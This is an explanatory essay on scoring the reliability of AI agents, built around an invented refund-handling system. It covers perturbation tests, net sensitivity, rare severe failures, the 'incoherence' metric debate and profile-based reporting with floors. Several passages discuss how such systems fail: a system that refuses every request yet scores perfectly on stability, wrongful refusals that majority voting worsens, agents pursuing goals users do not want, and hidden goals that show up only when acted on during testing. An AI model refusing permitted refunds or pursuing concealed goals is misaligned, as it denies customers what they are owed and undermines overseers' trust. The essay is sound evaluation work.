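Suppose the shop's owner and the tester have agreed on the weights, the common scale and the rule for combining families. They then add a third system, C, to the comparison with A and B. C refuses every request. Its decision never changes under paraphrase, formatting or social pressure, so it scores 1.00 on all three. Neither A nor B can rank ahead of C under any set of weights, the geometric mean, the minimum or a vote among the families.

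### Stability that is really insensitivity

Few systems are as crude as C, but skipping any part of the message makes a system somewhat more stable. To detect this, the tester can take requests that a system refuses because the order is too old, change the order date to fall within the 30 days, and count how many refusals become refunds. Say A changes its decision in 93 of 100 such requests, B in 70 and C in none.

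Adding this result to the average as a fourth component barely helps. With equal weights A scores 0.85, B 0.78 and C 0.75, so a system that cannot grant a refund comes within 0.03 of B. Subtracting works better:

net sensitivity = share of necessary changes made − share of harmless edits that change the decision

This gives 0.75 for A, 0.50 for B and 0 for C. A system that decides by coin toss also gets 0, because it changes half of its decisions whether or not the edit calls for a change. But a system that makes 95% of the necessary changes and flips on 45% of harmless edits gets 0.50, the same as B, so the tester still has to report both rates.

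A system can also do well on both kinds of test and still be consistently wrong. If the refund system treated the 30-day limit as 28 days, it would react to a changed date and ignore pleading, but it would turn away every customer who wrote on day 29 or 30. Rabanser and colleagues warn more broadly that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its user does not want.

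### Rare severe failures

If a system pays ten times the price in one run out of 1,000, a test of 300 runs has a 74% chance of containing no such payment. A single such payment would lower the average score by about 0.003, which is too little to notice.

If n runs contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 1% for 300 runs. SIL 4, an industrial safety standard that Rabanser and colleagues cite, requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. Demonstrating that by sampling alone would take about 300,000 runs without a failure, and the tester would have to start again after every model update.

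It is more efficient to look for severe failures deliberately, for example with requests that mention several prices or currencies. In the customer-service tasks that Rabanser and colleagues analysed, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model, so the amount paid is a sensible place to start. The failure rate on such requests is a poor estimate of the rate for ordinary customers, so it needs a separate line in the report. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average for a similar reason.

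### Scores that developers optimise

Once a score is public, developers will try to raise it, and some ways of doing so make the system worse. For example, the system might wrongly refuse a particular request 70% of the time, even though the customer is within the 30 days. If the developer then has the system decide 21 times and act on the majority, two customers making this request will get the same answer 95% of the time instead of 58%, but the share of wrong refusals will rise from 70% to 97%.

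Voting helps on requests where the system's usual answer is right, so its overall effect depends on the mix of requests. A consistency score rises whether the usual answer is right or wrong.

Developers can also train on published paraphrases, so the tester needs fresh ones. Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests that generate new variants each time, by renaming database fields, reordering responses or changing how often tools fail. A tester can estimate how much of a system's score comes from familiarity with the public wordings by also running it on fresh ones. If it scores 0.95 on the public wordings and 0.80 on the fresh ones, 0.80 is the better guide to what customers will see.

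### When the score is a ratio

Hägele and colleagues, who define incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, wanted to know how advanced AI systems will fail. Such a system might steadily pursue a wrong goal, or it might act erratically. They split a system's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the system's average answer lies from the correct one. Variance is how much its individual answers scatter around that average. Over a set of questions:

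incoherence = total variance ÷ total error

At 0, the system makes the same errors every time. At 1, all of its error comes from scatter.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, with at least 30 samples per question in most experiments. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and a set of safety questions. The most consistent finding was that variance made up a larger share of a model's error when the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Because models also reason longer on hard questions, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers still had more variance, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

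The effect of model size was less uniform. As the Qwen3 models grew, incoherence fell on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose in a noisy trend. When several answers were averaged, variance fell in inverse proportion to their number and bias did not change.

The ratio and the quality of the system can move in opposite directions. The first two rows of this table are invented. The refund rows treat refusal as the correct answer and use half the squared difference between each decision and the correct one, so the error equals the share of runs that do not refuse.

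| Case | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Stronger model | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Refund system, clean | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Refund system, loyalty mentioned | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Same wrong answer every time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The stronger model has a fifth of the weaker model's error and scatters less than half as much, yet its incoherence is twice as high. In the refund system, the loyalty remark doubles the error and increases both of its parts, but incoherence falls from 0.77 to 0.55. A tester who used 1 minus incoherence as a coherence score would report that an irrelevant remark had made the system more coherent.

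On a single pass-or-fail test, incoherence equals the pass rate. If a model passes with probability p, its squared error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so incoherence, the ratio of variance to squared error, is p. A test that the model passes 90% of the time therefore has an incoherence of 0.9. For this reason, comparisons at equal accuracy, such as the one between longer and shorter answers, are stronger evidence than comparisons between models of different ability.

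Critics argued that the name "incoherence" suggests a lack of stable goals, which the ratio doesn't measure. A broken system that always gives the same output has an incoherence of 0, and one that almost never errs can have an incoherence near 1. They also argued that the paper emphasised the settings in which larger models were more incoherent, although in most experiments the ratio stayed level or fell with size. Part of the evidence on size comes from small networks that the researchers trained to imitate an optimisation procedure, where larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. The critics replied that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, so it is weak evidence about a capable system with a wrong goal.

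The researchers changed some of their wording in response. They now call the measure "error incoherence" and state in their summary that it describes what errors look like rather than how often they occur. They also describe its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent, but they stand by the finding on length. They argue that rare errors that differ each time are less dangerous than errors that serve the same wrong end, and that a hidden goal would show up as bias. The hidden goal would show up only if the system acts on it during the test.

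For the refund shop, the missing columns matter more than the naming dispute. The owner can use the ratio to see whether the system's mistakes are repeatable, which helps in deciding how to fix them, but the ratio is useful only alongside the error itself. Computing it also requires a correct answer for every item, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't be used for open-ended requests where nobody has decided what the right reply is.

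### Whether the components measure one thing

Averaging paraphrase, formatting and social pressure assumes that they are all signs of one underlying property. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, doubt that published metrics share one. They treat responses as points in a space where similar responses lie close together, and they sort nine metrics by what each computes there:

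- Five measure instability, or how far responses move when the tester changes the wording, assigned persona, length of conversation, language or reasoning mode.
- Two measure position: the distance of the average response from a reference, and the width of the range of responses.
- One measures coverage, or whether the responses include both sides of a contested question.

The ninth metric, the bias of a judge model, stands apart because it describes the measuring instrument.

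A system can score well on position despite high instability. If a shop's policy prescribes a partial refund, and a system refuses half of the customers and pays the other half in full, its average on the scale of generosity is exactly a partial refund. Its distance from the correct answer is therefore 0, although it never gives that answer. Sakhawat and colleagues acknowledge that very unstable outputs can average out to the target in this way.

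Some of the five instability metrics also depend on others by definition. The language score is the average distance between languages divided by the instability under paraphrase. If two systems each shift by 1.5 units between English and French, but the first varies by 0.5 under paraphrase and the second by 1.5, their language scores are 3 and 1. The second system is less steady under paraphrase but looks steadier across languages, so averaging the two metrics would partly offset its paraphrase instability.

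Sakhawat and colleagues take their method from psychology, where researchers measure several traits with several methods to separate the traits from the effects of the methods. If a system's behavior changes a lot between languages but little between paraphrases, they attribute the change to language and not to general instability. They exclude arithmetic, formal logic and code from the framework because changing one character can reverse the result. Refund replies have the same problem, since the word "not" can reverse the decision.

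A tester can also use data to check whether components vary together. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions, rates 28 systems on ten capabilities. For each capability, it reports the range across systems and the correlation with a composite of the other nine. "Holding ambiguity" has one of the widest ranges in English, 5.67 points on a ten-point scale, but still has a correlation of 0.961 with the rest. Ten ratings that agree this closely provide little more information than a single ranking. The agreement may come partly from the judge, because a single model supplied all the ratings in this analysis, and its overall assessment of a system could affect every rating.

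Lee and Park had the opposite difficulty. Two of their six consistency metrics barely separated the models or the conditions. One measured how many facts from the scenario a reply retained, and most replies scored near the maximum because the facts were easy to recover from the prompt. The other measured how concentrated the chosen actions were, and it stayed around 0.65 to 0.70. But the rate at which a model reversed its decision when it saw its own earlier answer ranged from 0.01 to 0.85 across models. In an equal-weight average of all six metrics, that difference of 0.84 would shrink to 0.14.

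Some of Lee and Park's models also gave repeated answers with very similar meaning but reversed their decisions when shown their earlier answer. Lee and Park therefore report a set of metrics instead of one score.

### The case for one number

A single score is still useful. Rabanser and colleagues compute theirs to let people compare agents, and plot it against release dates to see whether reliability is improving. An owner choosing among twenty systems won't read an eight-line profile of each, but can at least use a total score to shorten the list.

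A total also limits selective reporting. If two equally good systems are tested on eight independent components, the chance that either one leads on all eight is under 1%, so each supplier can almost always advertise a lead on something. A total with weights fixed in advance leaves them nothing to choose.

An average is also more precise than its parts. With 100 requests per family, B's score on each family is typically off by 0.04, but its average over three families is off by only about 0.023. This precision is useful for tracking one system over time, because the weights and conversions stay the same and any flaws in them matter less. A fall in the average after a model update is a good reason to look more closely.

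However, the average can stay the same when the scores behind it change. If A's score under social pressure fell from 0.55 to 0.45 while its paraphrase and formatting scores each rose from 0.95 to 1.00, its average would stay at 0.817. The tracking chart would be flat, even though a customer who pleads would get a different decision more than half of the time.

### Profiles and floors

The simplest addition to the total is a measure of how uneven the components are. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese language models, reports such a measure across 22 capability dimensions, based on the standard deviation divided by the mean. This ratio is 0.23 for A and 0 for B. The owner can tell from it that A's average hides variation between components, but not where that variation is. The system that always refuses also gets 0.

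The tester should therefore list the score for every family of perturbations and mark the worst one. If a family includes several strengths, the tester should also report the one at which performance breaks down, such as Golsefid's Collapse Point. Alongside the scores, the owner needs minimum results that a high average cannot make up for.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, draft of September 2026) proposes a standard report of this kind for banks and insurers. Each profile is a claim with evidence and conditions rather than a single score. The claim is that the agent works reliably at a stated level of autonomy, in a stated field of use, for stated kinds of action and under stated controls. The profile also includes pass-or-fail conditions called floors, and a failed safety floor blocks the profile even if average performance is high.

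Several of their other rules would suit a perturbation test:

- The profile covers one deployment, including its tools and access rights. A system that can only read orders needs a different profile from the same system with permission to move money.
- Each entry states where the evidence came from: a measurement, the system's settings, a document, the word of a named owner, or nowhere.
- The profile has an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it early, such as a new model or the removal of an important control.
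- Only agents tested in a shared environment, with a hidden and rotating set of scenarios, receive comparative grades.

*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) proposes a method for describing what a model can do in particular applications, and also gives each entry an evidence level. If nobody can verify a capability, the method labels it unverifiable instead of presenting a judge model's opinion as a measurement.

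How high each floor should be depends on who checks the system's work. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. If an employee approves every refund, the shop can accept lower floors than if the system pays customers directly. As with the weights, the owner should set the floors before seeing the results.

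Chance also affects whether a system meets a floor. If the floor is 0.80 and a system's true score is exactly 0.80, its measured score will fall below the floor in about half of all tests. A fairer rule is to pass the system if its whole 95% interval lies above the floor, fail it if the whole interval lies below, and otherwise test it on more requests. A test can also miss severe failures. A system that overpays in one of every 1,000 runs on average has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without overpaying.

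### A sample report for systems A and B

The report starts with the protocol, because the scores mean little without it. All entries are invented.

| Part of the protocol | Entry |
|---|---|
| Systems | A and B, each with its dated model version and the full text of the shop's policy |
| Clean condition | Default sampling settings, frozen order database and clock, new conversation for every run |
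| Timing | Clean and perturbed runs in random order over the same two days |
| Requests | 100 real customer messages per line of the results, plus 1,000 runs with unusual amounts |
| Score for harmless changes | Share of requests with the same decision in one clean and one perturbed run |
| Weights | One third each for paraphrase, formatting and social pressure, fixed before the test |
| Valid until | 90 days after the test, or any change of model, policy text or tools |

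The results show 95% intervals in brackets. The last line but one gives the upper limit of the failure rate instead.

| Measure | Floor | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same decision in two clean runs | none | 0.96 (0.90–0.98) | 0.81 (0.72–0.87) |
| Same decision after paraphrase | 0.70 | 0.95 (0.89–0.98), passes | 0.80 (0.71–0.87), passes |
| Same decision after formatting change | 0.70 | 0.95 (0.89–0.98), passes | 0.80 (0.71–0.87), passes |
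| Same decision under social pressure | 0.70 | 0.55 (0.45–0.64), **fails** | 0.80 (0.71–0.87), passes |
| Refund granted after date moves inside the limit | 0.80 | 0.93 (0.86–0.97), passes | 0.70 (0.60–0.78), **fails** |
| Correct decision in clean runs | 0.80 | 0.91 (0.84–0.95), passes | 0.84 (0.76–0.90), undecided |
| Payments above the price in 1,000 runs | 0 | 0 (up to 0.3%), passes | 2 (up to 0.6%), **fails** |
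| Average of the three harmless families | none | 0.82 (0.78–0.85) | 0.80 (0.75–0.85) |

The report should also state that B leads if social pressure is weighted above 0.375, and that the 0.017 difference between the averages has an interval from −0.04 to 0.08. The tester can attach the most costly conversations, such as B's two overpayments, in full below the tables.

The systems' averages differ by 0.02, but their faults are quite different. B scores 0.80 in every family, almost the same as the 0.81 agreement between its two clean runs. The perturbations therefore have no visible effect on B, which is inconsistent even without them. A is steady from run to run, so its drop from 0.96 to 0.55 under social pressure is a real reaction to pleading and threats.

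Neither system should pay customers unsupervised, since each falls below at least one floor. A is easier to work around, because its failure has a known trigger. If the shop can reliably recognise messages that contain pleas or threats, it can pass them to an employee and let A handle the rest. The shop can't do this with B, because nothing in the customer's message indicates when B's decision will change.
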